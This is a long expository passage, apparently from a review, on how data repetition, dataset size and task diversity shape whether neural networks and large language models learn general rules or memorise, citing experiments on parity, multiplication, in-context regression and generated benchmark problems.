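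In the GCD runs, each repeated pair appeared only about once every 200,000 examples, or once every 3,000 batches. Charton and Kempe suggest that networks process repeated examples differently from new ones, but they did not look for such a difference inside the networks.

### What a second look at a batch reveals

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason why repetition can help. In the simplest version of their task, each input is a list of *d* random numbers. A hidden weighted sum of those numbers, *z*, determines the label *y*. The network has to find the weights, which define a direction in the input space.

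Theorists classify learning methods by the averages they can obtain from the data. A *statistical query* returns the average of any chosen function of the input and the label. A *correlational* query returns only the average of the label multiplied by some function of the input. With squared error as the loss, a gradient step on a fresh batch gives only correlational information, because the label appears in the gradient just once, multiplied by a function of the input.

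Suppose the label is *y* = *z*³ − 3*z*, where *z* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most direct clue to the hidden direction would be a correlation between *y* and *z*, but the average of *yz* is

average of *z*⁴ − 3 × average of *z*² = 3 − 3 = 0.

The average of *y*³*z*, however, is 324. A method that could cube the labels would therefore find the direction easily.

Reusing a batch transforms the labels in roughly this way. The first gradient step adds to the weights a small multiple of each input, scaled by its own label. When the same input *x* comes back, the signal entering a neuron has shifted from its old value *u* by an amount that depends on *y*. In simplified form, the label's contribution to the second gradient is

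*y* × σ′(*u* + *cy*) × *x*,

where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response and *c* depends on the step size. Expanding this in powers of *y* gives terms in *y*², *y*³ and so on. A fresh input gives no such terms, because its label has had no effect on the weights yet.

Dandi and colleagues proved that two steps on the same batch are enough for a broad class of targets. In simulations with 5,000 input numbers and the cubic label above, a network that reused one batch of 15,000 examples had partly found the direction after two steps, while a network given a new batch at each step learned nothing. Both networks failed on *y* = *z*⁴ − 6*z*² + 3, which is the same for *z* and −*z*, so no transformation of the label correlates with *z*.

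### Chance imbalances in small samples

This explanation does not cover tasks whose labels take only two values, such as odd and even in sparse parity. If we write the labels as +1 and −1, then *y*² is always 1 and *y*³ equals *y*, so transforming the labels adds no information. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that small datasets still speed up training on parity.

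The main example uses inputs of 20 bits, which gives 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs, and has six secret positions. A two-layer network learned the task in 1,500 steps when trained on a random sample of 16,384 inputs. It needed more than 2,000 steps when trained on all million. Both runs used their whole dataset at every step, so they repeated examples equally often and had no random variation between batches. More frequent repetition and less noisy gradients therefore cannot explain the difference.

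Liu and colleagues estimate that training on the smaller dataset takes about a hundredth of the computation. Most of the difference arises because each step on the larger dataset processes 64 times as many examples. Surprisingly, the number of steps also falls by at least a quarter.

They explain it with a model small enough to analyse, a single neuron that outputs ½*a*(*w*·*x*)². The first-layer weights *w* have to pick out two secret positions among *d*, and *a* is the second-layer weight. The gradient for *w* is proportional to *a*, which starts near zero, so *w* learns slowly until *a* has grown. The two-weight model that outputs *a* × *b* has a plateau for the same reason.

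The gradient for *a* is proportional to the average of *y*(*w*·*x*)². Over all possible inputs, this average is 2*w*₁*w*₂, typically about 1/*d* at the start. In a random sample of *N* inputs, chance alone makes it about 1/√*N*, which is larger than 1/*d* when *N* is below *d*². With *d* = 100 and *N* = 1,000, for example, the average is about 0.03 in the sample and 0.01 over all inputs. Repeating the sample pushes *a* in the same direction at every step, whereas chance imbalances in fresh batches largely cancel out. The imbalance doesn't need to contain any information about the secret positions, because it only has to make *a* larger.

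This account predicts that a small sample should help even if its labels are random. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with the true ones. On parity, this sped up learning about as much as starting with true labels did. The method also worked for a transformer learning modular addition, where the random-label phase took a fifth of training. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because random labels could not have taught the networks anything about the task.

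The account also implies that adjusting the layers directly should shrink the advantage of small samples, and it did. On parity, the gap disappeared when the researchers gave the first layer smaller starting weights and the later layers larger ones. Raising the first layer's learning rate greatly reduced the gap. In transformers, the weights that determine attention mattered most. Networks trained on fresh parity data did best when these weights started at eight times their usual size. Networks that made 100 passes over a small set did best at twice the usual size, and those whose dataset grew in six stages did best at the usual size.

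No single adjustment worked on every task. Normalising the signals that determine attention, now a common practice, almost closed the gap on parity but slowed learning on modular addition. Networks trained on small samples were less sensitive to such choices. When a network fails to learn from fresh data, the default settings may therefore be as much the cause as the data. Charton and Kempe got the same ranking with four optimiser settings, but none of those changed the size of the initial weights in individual layers.

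It is less clear whether this account explains Charton and Kempe's results. Chance imbalances in 50 million examples are only 1.4 times as large as in 100 million, yet on multiplication 22 of 25 networks reached 50% accuracy with the smaller set and none of 30 did with the larger. Liu and colleagues' networks also benefited from training on a small set alone before a large one, whereas Charton and Kempe's two-set training failed when each batch came from only one of the sets. Repetition may help for a different reason on those tasks. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, propose that it helps a transformer learn sooner which few tokens to attend to, something it learns more slowly when the data is more diverse.

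### When an intermediate amount of data is fastest

So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, asked whether more data keeps speeding up learning once a network has enough to generalise. Their main task comes from biology, where researchers align two strings of DNA letters by filling in a table of scores. Each inner cell takes the largest of three numbers:

- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
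- the cell above, minus 5
- the cell to the left, minus 5.

With strings of five letters, the table has 36 cells and there are about a million possible inputs. For this task, So and colleagues trained small transformers on 200 to 100,000 examples and counted the training steps until the models got 98% of new tables completely right. The models needed the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size and more steps at larger sizes. With larger datasets they still needed fewer passes over the data, so they were slower only in the number of steps.

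For three-digit multiplication, more examples sped up learning up to a point and then made little difference. But larger datasets did slow learning when the researchers had networks write out the partial products of four-digit numbers before adding them. The distinction between alignment and multiplication therefore doesn't explain the slowdown alone.

To distinguish learning the rule from memorising examples, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each target table. These bits stayed fixed during training, but nothing in the input predicted them, so a network could only memorise them. With small datasets, accuracy on the training tables and on their random bits rose at about the same time, while accuracy on new tables stayed low. With larger datasets, the networks predicted the 36-cell tables correctly before they had memorised the four bits.

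Early in training, the gap between the two training scores was about the same as the accuracy on new tables. A partly learned rule therefore seems to help a network fit its training set while it is still memorising, instead of replacing the memorised answers afterwards. Networks also took longer to memorise the random bits as the dataset grew. This may contribute to the slowdown, but it cannot explain why one task slows down and another doesn't.

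For that, So and colleagues used rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. The network is given the first row and must output the next eight. Under Rule 90, a cell's next value is the XOR of its left and right neighbours, so it is 1 if they differ. Rule 150 is the three-cell XOR from Gray's experiment with a hidden entry, and Rule 110 is less symmetrical. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about a cell's next value disappears if you know no cells, the most informative cell or the most informative pair of cells from the previous row.

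| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5% | 9% | 75% | faster, then level |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | slower beyond a certain size |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 0% | rarely generalised at any size |

Rule 110 gives a network easy partial clues from the start. For example, its output is 1 for five of the eight possible patterns. Under Rule 90, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the output without knowing the other, but this is exactly true only across all possible rows. In a finite sample, one output will by chance be slightly more common, or will occur slightly more often with a particular value of one neighbour. These accidental clues are weaker in larger samples, which would explain why more data slows learning.

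So and colleagues tested this by supplying stronger clues. They trained networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. If a row has 14 ones, two given cells differ only 44% of the time, so guessing 0 for the next value is right 56% of the time. With larger datasets, these networks needed far fewer steps to learn Rule 90, even though the test still used ordinary random rows.

In a second test, the researchers built two kinds of dataset, each with 2,000 examples and the same target rows. In one kind, they chose the starting rows so that no single cell gave any clue to the first step. Networks took longer on average to fit that kind. This supports the explanation, but balancing the rows also changed other properties of the inputs. The test also measured how fast networks fitted the training set, not how well they generalised.

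So and colleagues did not measure such clues in the alignment task, so their explanation for that slowdown remains a conjecture. It also differs from Liu and colleagues' explanation. On parity, small samples still helped after Liu and colleagues balanced the inputs and removed any link between single inputs and the label. A small sample can therefore help without accidental clues, although such clues can help with Rule 90.

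### Rules that fresh data alone did not teach

Some tasks are hard because a network must combine many parts of the input before it can do better than guessing. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *cycle task* to isolate this difficulty. The input lists the links of a graph in random order. The links form either two separate rings of *n* points each or one ring of 2*n* points, and the network must decide whether two marked points are connected.

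The task is easy to solve by following the links one at a time. But any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a network that combines fewer than *n* of them cannot tell the cases apart. A transformer with 10 million weights still failed on rings of seven or more points after 100,000 training steps, each with 512 fresh examples. For larger transformers, the number of steps needed also rose rapidly as the rings grew.

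Abbe and colleagues define a task's *globality* as the smallest number of tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs, gives any useful clue to the answer. They conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays fixed as inputs get longer. Under certain technical assumptions, they prove that training fails on a variant with either one ring or three.

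Fresh data can also teach a shortcut on such tasks. When Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 random links among 24 points instead of rings, it passed 80% accuracy within about 2,000 steps. Their tests suggest it mostly relied on how many links each marked point had, since well-connected points are more likely to be joined. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that the choice of training graphs affects whether a transformer learns this kind of shortcut or an algorithm. The best training sets left out graphs with paths too long for the network's number of layers, but kept those at the limit.

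A more direct remedy is to train the network on the intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to write out the path from one marked point until it reached the other or returned to the start. Each step requires finding only one link, and the networks learned the task easily. However, networks trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve. They succeeded when the researchers limited the input at each step to the original question and the latest step, so that each step was the same small problem.

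Multiplying two four-digit numbers causes similar trouble. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer transformer got less than 1% of products right after ordinary training, and a twelve-layer one did no better. The loss on the middle digits stopped falling, so the problem was not memorisation. They describe training in epochs, so the experiment does not test fresh sampling.

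If *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the tens digits and so on, the running total for column *k* is

*t*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from column *k* − 1.

The last digit of *t*ₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 23 × 45, the totals are 15, then 12 + 10 + 1 = 23, then 8 + 2 = 10. From right to left, the digits are 5, 3 and 0, with a final carry of 1, so the answer is 1,035. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits. The networks soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the other four.

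Bai and colleagues compared this network with one that had learned the task perfectly. The successful network had trained with written-out working, which the researchers gradually removed until only the question and answer remained. Its first layer formed products of pairs of digits, and its second layer collected the ones needed for each column. The running total was much easier to read from the successful network's internal activity than from the failed network's. The researchers then trained a network without any written working but added a term to the loss that rewarded it for representing the running totals, which was enough for it to learn multiplication.

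They conclude that transformers struggle to learn links between distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei put the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for updating a cell from numbers of up to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it got every tested product right, up to 4,096 bits.

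That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the grid already contains all the products and the training data gave the correct next state for every step. The network only had to learn to move numbers along diagonals and carry. Transformers also learned the single steps perfectly in Wei's set-up, but made errors when they repeated them on larger grids. The experiment does show that how hard a rule is to learn depends heavily on the form of the input and on which intermediate results the training data includes.

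Training on fresh random inputs makes storing examples useless, but it doesn't by itself make the rule easy to find, so the network may still learn nothing at all.

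## When the tasks, and not only the inputs, are drawn at random

The networks discussed so far have mostly had a single task each, such as addition or sorting. Researchers also train networks on many tasks at once, hoping they will learn a rule for working out a new task from a few examples. If the training tasks come from a fixed list, the network can memorise the list, even if no input ever repeats.

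Suppose a sequence contains the pairs 1 → 3, 4 → 12 and 5 → 15, followed by 7. A network that infers the task answers 21, because every output is three times its input. The next sequence may use a different multiplier. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a network works out the task from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

### Two ideal predictors

Many studies use linear regression. A task is a list of *d* numbers, **w**, and the output for an input **x** is **w**·**x** plus random noise with variance σ². For each sequence, the sampler picks one of *K* training tasks and draws new inputs and noise. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares trained transformers with two predictors, each optimal under a different assumption.

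The *memorising predictor* assumes that the task is one of the *K* on the list. It averages the listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

**w** = Σᵢ πᵢ**w**ᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−*E*ᵢ/(2σ²)),

where *E*ᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task *i* makes on the examples. The *generalising predictor* assumes that the task comes from the full distribution, in which each number in **w** follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate is then *ridge regression*,

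**w** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**,

where each row of X is one example's input, **y** holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. With a single input number, this becomes Σ*xy*/(Σ*x*² + σ²). It is an ordinary least-squares fit, except that σ² pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

Suppose the list contains only the slopes 0.5 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The table shows each predictor's estimate of the slope when the true slope is 1, which is new, and when it is 0.5, which is on the list. For simplicity, the noise in these examples happens to be zero.

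| Inputs shown | New slope 1: memorising | New slope 1: generalising | Listed slope 0.5: memorising | Listed slope 0.5: generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

After one example of the new slope, the two estimates nearly agree. After two, the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on 0.5, the closest slope on its list, and further examples only increase that weight. On the listed slope it does better than ridge regression, and training contains only listed slopes. The memorising predictor therefore has the lowest expected training loss any network could reach. Fresh inputs give an unbiased gradient of this loss, so the gradient favours memorising the list.

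Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, prefer "specialising" to "memorising" here, because such a network stores tasks and not training sequences. The network works on every new input from a stored task but fails on other tasks, so its memorised list behaves more like a shortcut than a lookup table of examples. Neither the training loss nor a test on new inputs from the stored tasks can reveal this. Training and testing both need fresh draws of whatever the rule is meant to cover. For example, if a network is supposed to fit any slope, both need new slopes.

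### The task-diversity threshold

A network trained on a fixed list of tasks may still learn the general method if the list is long enough. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to about a million tasks. Each task consisted of eight numbers, each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the main runs used 128 million sequences.

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew beyond that, the network increasingly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks but did slightly worse on listed ones.

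The researchers then trained on two and four times as many sequences without changing the lists. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training generally made the network rely on the list more, as would be expected from more practice on each task. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, it instead moved the network closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues call the point between these two numbers the *task-diversity threshold*. Each task on a list of 32,768 had already come up about 3,900 times in the main runs, so the network had many opportunities to memorise it.

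At this length, the memorising predictor still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the list was not practically the same as the full distribution. At intermediate list lengths, the network also did better than a memorising predictor whose tasks the researchers had blurred by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the network had not just stored a blurred version of the list. It may have had enough room to store the list itself. By the standard count for its design, the network had about 1.6 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold over 20 bits for each of the 262,144 numbers on the list, although it would also need a way to find the right task.

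The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ with 32. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to fill the space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised it. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

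### Generalising first, memorising later

In grokking, a network memorises its examples first and generalises later. A network trained on a fixed list of tasks can do the reverse. When the number of tasks was below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' smaller networks approached ridge regression early in training, then moved away from it towards the memorising predictor. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*. The difference from grokking makes sense, because a rule for modular addition gets every training example right, whereas ridge regression never does quite as well on the listed tasks as the memorising predictor.

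Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the change as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors. After *N* training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*.

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the listed tasks, and *C* is how much more complex that predictor is. To estimate a predictor's complexity, the researchers compressed its code and data with standard programs and raised the size of the smallest file to a power β. They fitted α, β and γ to trained networks.

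Early in training, *C* dominates and the network uses the simpler, generalising method. As *N* grows, the better fit counts for more, until memorising takes over at

*N* = (*C*/(γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list delays this change because it takes more space to store and has a smaller advantage over ridge regression. If α were 0.5, a list that doubled *C* and halved Δ*L* would delay the change 16-fold. This resembles the critical dataset size for inputs, at which a rule starts to take less space than stored examples. But here the list fits the training data better than ridge regression does, so enough training can make up for the extra space it takes.

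Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task and on guessing which balls come out of an urn. It predicted the transformers' outputs closely, including for list lengths and training times they had not used to fit it. As the formula implies, the time until memorising took over grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks also memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller β in the formula. But the size of a compressed file is only a rough measure of how complex a method is for a transformer, and the three constants were fitted to the networks. The formula therefore describes when the change happens better than it explains why simpler methods come first.

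Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for linear regression. They studied kernel machines with fixed features and wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of increasingly complicated terms. The machines learn the simple terms first. They start by predicting as if every task were the average of the list, then learn a term based on Σ*y***x**, the sum of each example's input multiplied by its output, which approximates ridge regression when there are many examples. Only later terms pick out particular tasks from the list. On this account, the general method is an unfinished version of the memorising one, and a network can generalise because it has not yet fully fitted its training data.

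Cagnetta and Christensen derived how much data each stage needs in another simple model. Each document consists of words drawn at random from one of *D* topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for *V* possible words. For an unfamiliar topic, the best prediction after *t* words gives each word the probability

(number of times it has appeared + 1)/(*t* + *V*).

The amount of data a network needs to learn this rule does not depend on the number of topics. To learn the topics, it needs more training words than the *D* × *V* probabilities it must store. With 512 topics and 32 possible words, that is 16,384. One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions. With many topics, there is a long period in which the network has seen enough data to learn the general rule but not the topics.

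### Four algorithms for Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from *K* chains with ten states each. A chain's table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The networks used four algorithms, depending on *K* and on how long they had trained:

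| | From how often each state occurs | From which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | predicts the states that have been common so far | predicts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorising | identifies the chain, then uses its stored table | identifies the chain more reliably, then uses its stored table |

For example, after the sequence A, B, A, B, A, the simpler generalising method gives A a slightly higher probability than B, while the better one predicts B.

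All the networks started with the simpler general method. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised the chains and never learned the better general method. With more, they abruptly learned that method, and the time this took did not depend on the number of chains. Networks trained on between about 94 and roughly 7,000 chains should eventually switch to memorising, but Gibson and colleagues expect those trained on more to generalise indefinitely.

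The two limits seem to have different causes. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit at 94 chains to a race between memorising the chains and learning the general method, since more chains take longer to memorise. When they made the network learn the general method more slowly, without changing what it could compute, the limit roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was in, the limit rose tenfold. Close to 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks, some learned the better general method early, and the rest had still not learned it after 50,000 steps.

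The limit near 7,000 appears to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In the memorising networks, the second attention layer averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into a *task vector*, a set of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers copied the task vector from a sequence of one chain into the run for another, the network predicted the next state from the first chain's table. In a simplified version of this circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the layers that turn it into predictions.

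The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because nobody can observe that a network will never memorise. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalisation lasted for shorter lists, and the time rose as if it would become infinite near 7,000. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that networks memorised gave a limit of about 5,000.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on a fixed list of tasks can generalise permanently. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller networks for four times as long and found the same threshold. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that, in the urn task, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with long lists. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this drift is inevitable as the data grows, unless something limits the network's size or its training. Gibson and colleagues' result is compatible with that conclusion, because a capacity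 limit like the one they propose would be one such limit. The threshold of about 2¹⁴ tasks therefore probably depends on the network and the length of training, and a larger network trained for longer may need more tasks to generalise.

A single network can also use both methods. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found transformers that recalled stored tasks when a sequence came from a task on the training list and used the sequence's own statistics when it came from a new one. The transformers represented the two kinds of information along nearly perpendicular directions of their internal activity. They could handle new tasks only if they had been trained on enough tasks.

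### The spread of the tasks

A sampler can draw a new task for every sequence and still leave out part of the task space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues studied this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), using linear tasks, each defined by ten numbers scaled so that the task is a point on a sphere. They drew training tasks only from within a certain angle of one pole, then tested the networks on tasks from the whole sphere, as far as the opposite pole.

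When the training region reached less than about 120° from the pole, networks did well inside it and worse outside. Once it reached 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. Networks trained on the wider regions must have learned something more general than the best predictor for their training tasks, because that predictor never estimates a task outside the training region. In ten dimensions, a region reaching 120° covers 94% of the sphere, so training left out only a small part. But the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where such a region covers only 75%.

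Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, varying the angle of the region the tasks came from. Networks trained on few tasks generally failed on new ones, even within the training region. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks there but not elsewhere. Networks generalised to the whole sphere only when the training tasks were numerous and widely spread.

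A network can generalise from a very short list of tasks if they are well chosen. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. It performed almost perfectly on new tasks and had not begun to memorise after a billion training sequences. They then trained transformers on lists of 256 tasks and adjusted the lists' kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. When the kurtosis matched that of a normal distribution, the transformer generalised throughout training. With an ordinary random list of the same length, it started to memorise. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the list matches the full distribution in such statistics, rather than on the number of tasks itself. That would explain why longer random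 lists help, since their statistics are usually closer to those of the full distribution.

However many tasks a sampler draws, a network may still fail on some others. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that a simplified transformer can handle combinations of the directions covered by its training tasks, including combinations absent from training, but not directions outside them. If the third number in every training task is zero, for instance, the network does not learn to use the third input, and it fails on tasks that depend on it. Covering every direction is not always enough, though. Goddard and colleagues' narrowest region included tasks with some component in all ten directions, and networks trained on it still failed on tasks outside it.

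Training on more tasks can even raise a network's error on the test tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error of a similar simplified transformer when the training and test tasks vary most in different directions. A longer list of training tasks lowers the test error if the two sets of tasks match well, but can raise it if they match badly, because the network adapts more closely to a distribution that differs from the test distribution.

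## Rules and recall in large language models

Most of the experiments so far used a known sampler, so researchers could calculate how often each kind of input appeared in training. Nobody can do this for a large language model, which learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. A right answer may come from a rule, a shortcut or a stored copy of the question, and even a newly written question may closely resemble something in the training text.

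Some of that text also appears many times, partly by design. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Repetition Mismatch* that developers repeat good text because it is scarce, while mostly using web pages once. In their experiments, a collection of Wikipedia articles had 117 million tokens, and the web text had about 10 billion. They cite earlier work in which a model learned as much from up to about four passes over a dataset as it would have from new text, but gained less from further passes. The number of repeats therefore varies by source, and outsiders seldom know it.

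Test questions also get into the training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that this contamination has recently become much worse and now affects base models, which have had no training beyond the initial text. Searching for exact copies of the test questions is not enough, because a word problem about 44 kiwis may need the same steps as one about 37 plums. Researchers therefore generate fresh problems, as they do for small networks. If there are enough possible problems, a model is unlikely to have seen the exact ones in the test, but it may still have been trained on the same steps with other numbers.

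### Early tests with generated problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on generated multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a task of picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Because it might have seen too few examples, the researchers trained an older model, GPT-3, further on about 1.8 million products. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training set but failed on larger ones. It still failed on them when the training examples included written-out working, and when the researchers spent $50,000 training it for 60 epochs in the hope of grokking.

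Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces from their training data. The partial calculations needed for a new problem had appeared more often in GPT-3's training data when it got the problem right than when it got it wrong. In one test of multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. A model that relied on its working would rarely get the right answer after making a mistake in it.

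In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular public collection of school mathematics questions, and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 new questions from each template, 5,000 in all. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

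Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, among the strongest models then available, also did significantly worse. The researchers concluded that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

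The evidence from irrelevant details is stronger than the evidence from new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that one model's score varied by more than 12 percentage points between different sets of 100 questions. But a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would, by luck alone, score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 such sets than on the worst. The gap would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but a 12-point gap would still be unremarkable.

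Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, accounting for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change on the new versions. For five of those eight, the change stopped being significant under all four alternative prompts. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the significant differences that remained in their later tests. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected, so the other 12 models may still have been affected. The retest does show that the original test mixed at least two things, difficulty with unfamiliar questions and difficulty with larger numbers. It did not test the effect of irrelevant details.

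### How newer models do

Later models handle rewording better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests for four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models handled paraphrases and spelling mistakes well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant context, where GPT-4o mini failed. But all four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. That looks like a shortcut that nearly always works, because questions in a familiar form rarely lack a numerical answer.

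*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Some open-weight models scored zero on the most distorted versions. According to Golsefid, the changes include ciphers and reversals, so a model has to decode the problem before solving it. A low score may therefore reflect trouble decoding the text rather than trouble with the mathematics.

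The best models have improved greatly at plain arithmetic since GPT-4. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 new problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. These three made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. They got every product right, and they cannot have looked up the answers for 20-digit numbers, because there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of them. A calculator would have got the long sums right, so the models presumably worked them out in text.

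Research problems are harder to generate, because somebody has to know the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had already solved in print. For example, one published calculation concerned a black hole-like object in five dimensions, and the new problem was to find the result in four. A solver has to understand the original method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

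GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with access to the web, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Without the web, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

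Producing these results takes both recall and something more general. Remembering the five-dimensional formulas does not give the four-dimensional answer, and two weaker models failed that problem because they used them unchanged. The researchers cannot rule out leaks, since some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems. But even a model that had seen many similar calculations would have to adapt them correctly to get 49 exact answers. The test does not show how far from published methods a problem can be before the models fail, because the contributors mostly chose problems that known techniques can solve.

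### Missing rules and slips

People who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums. A language model might likewise have a correct procedure and sometimes carry it out wrongly. If each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums contained a single slip, it made about one slip per 9,000 columns on sums of 300 or more digits. At that rate, slips would be too rare to notice on short sums but would make about one in nine sums of 1,000 digits wrong.

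Dziri and colleagues argued that language models must fail on long problems because errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of getting *n* steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. But this argument applies equally to a model that has learned the rule. It also sets no lower limit on ε, which is evidently very small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

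Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent slips do not fit the data well. They propose that attention is slightly imprecise, so a little of it goes to the wrong tokens. These small errors add up over a long input, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, and two fitted numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which an answer can go wrong. For *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to

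accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table compares this with independent slips, using invented rates that give both the same accuracy at length 100.

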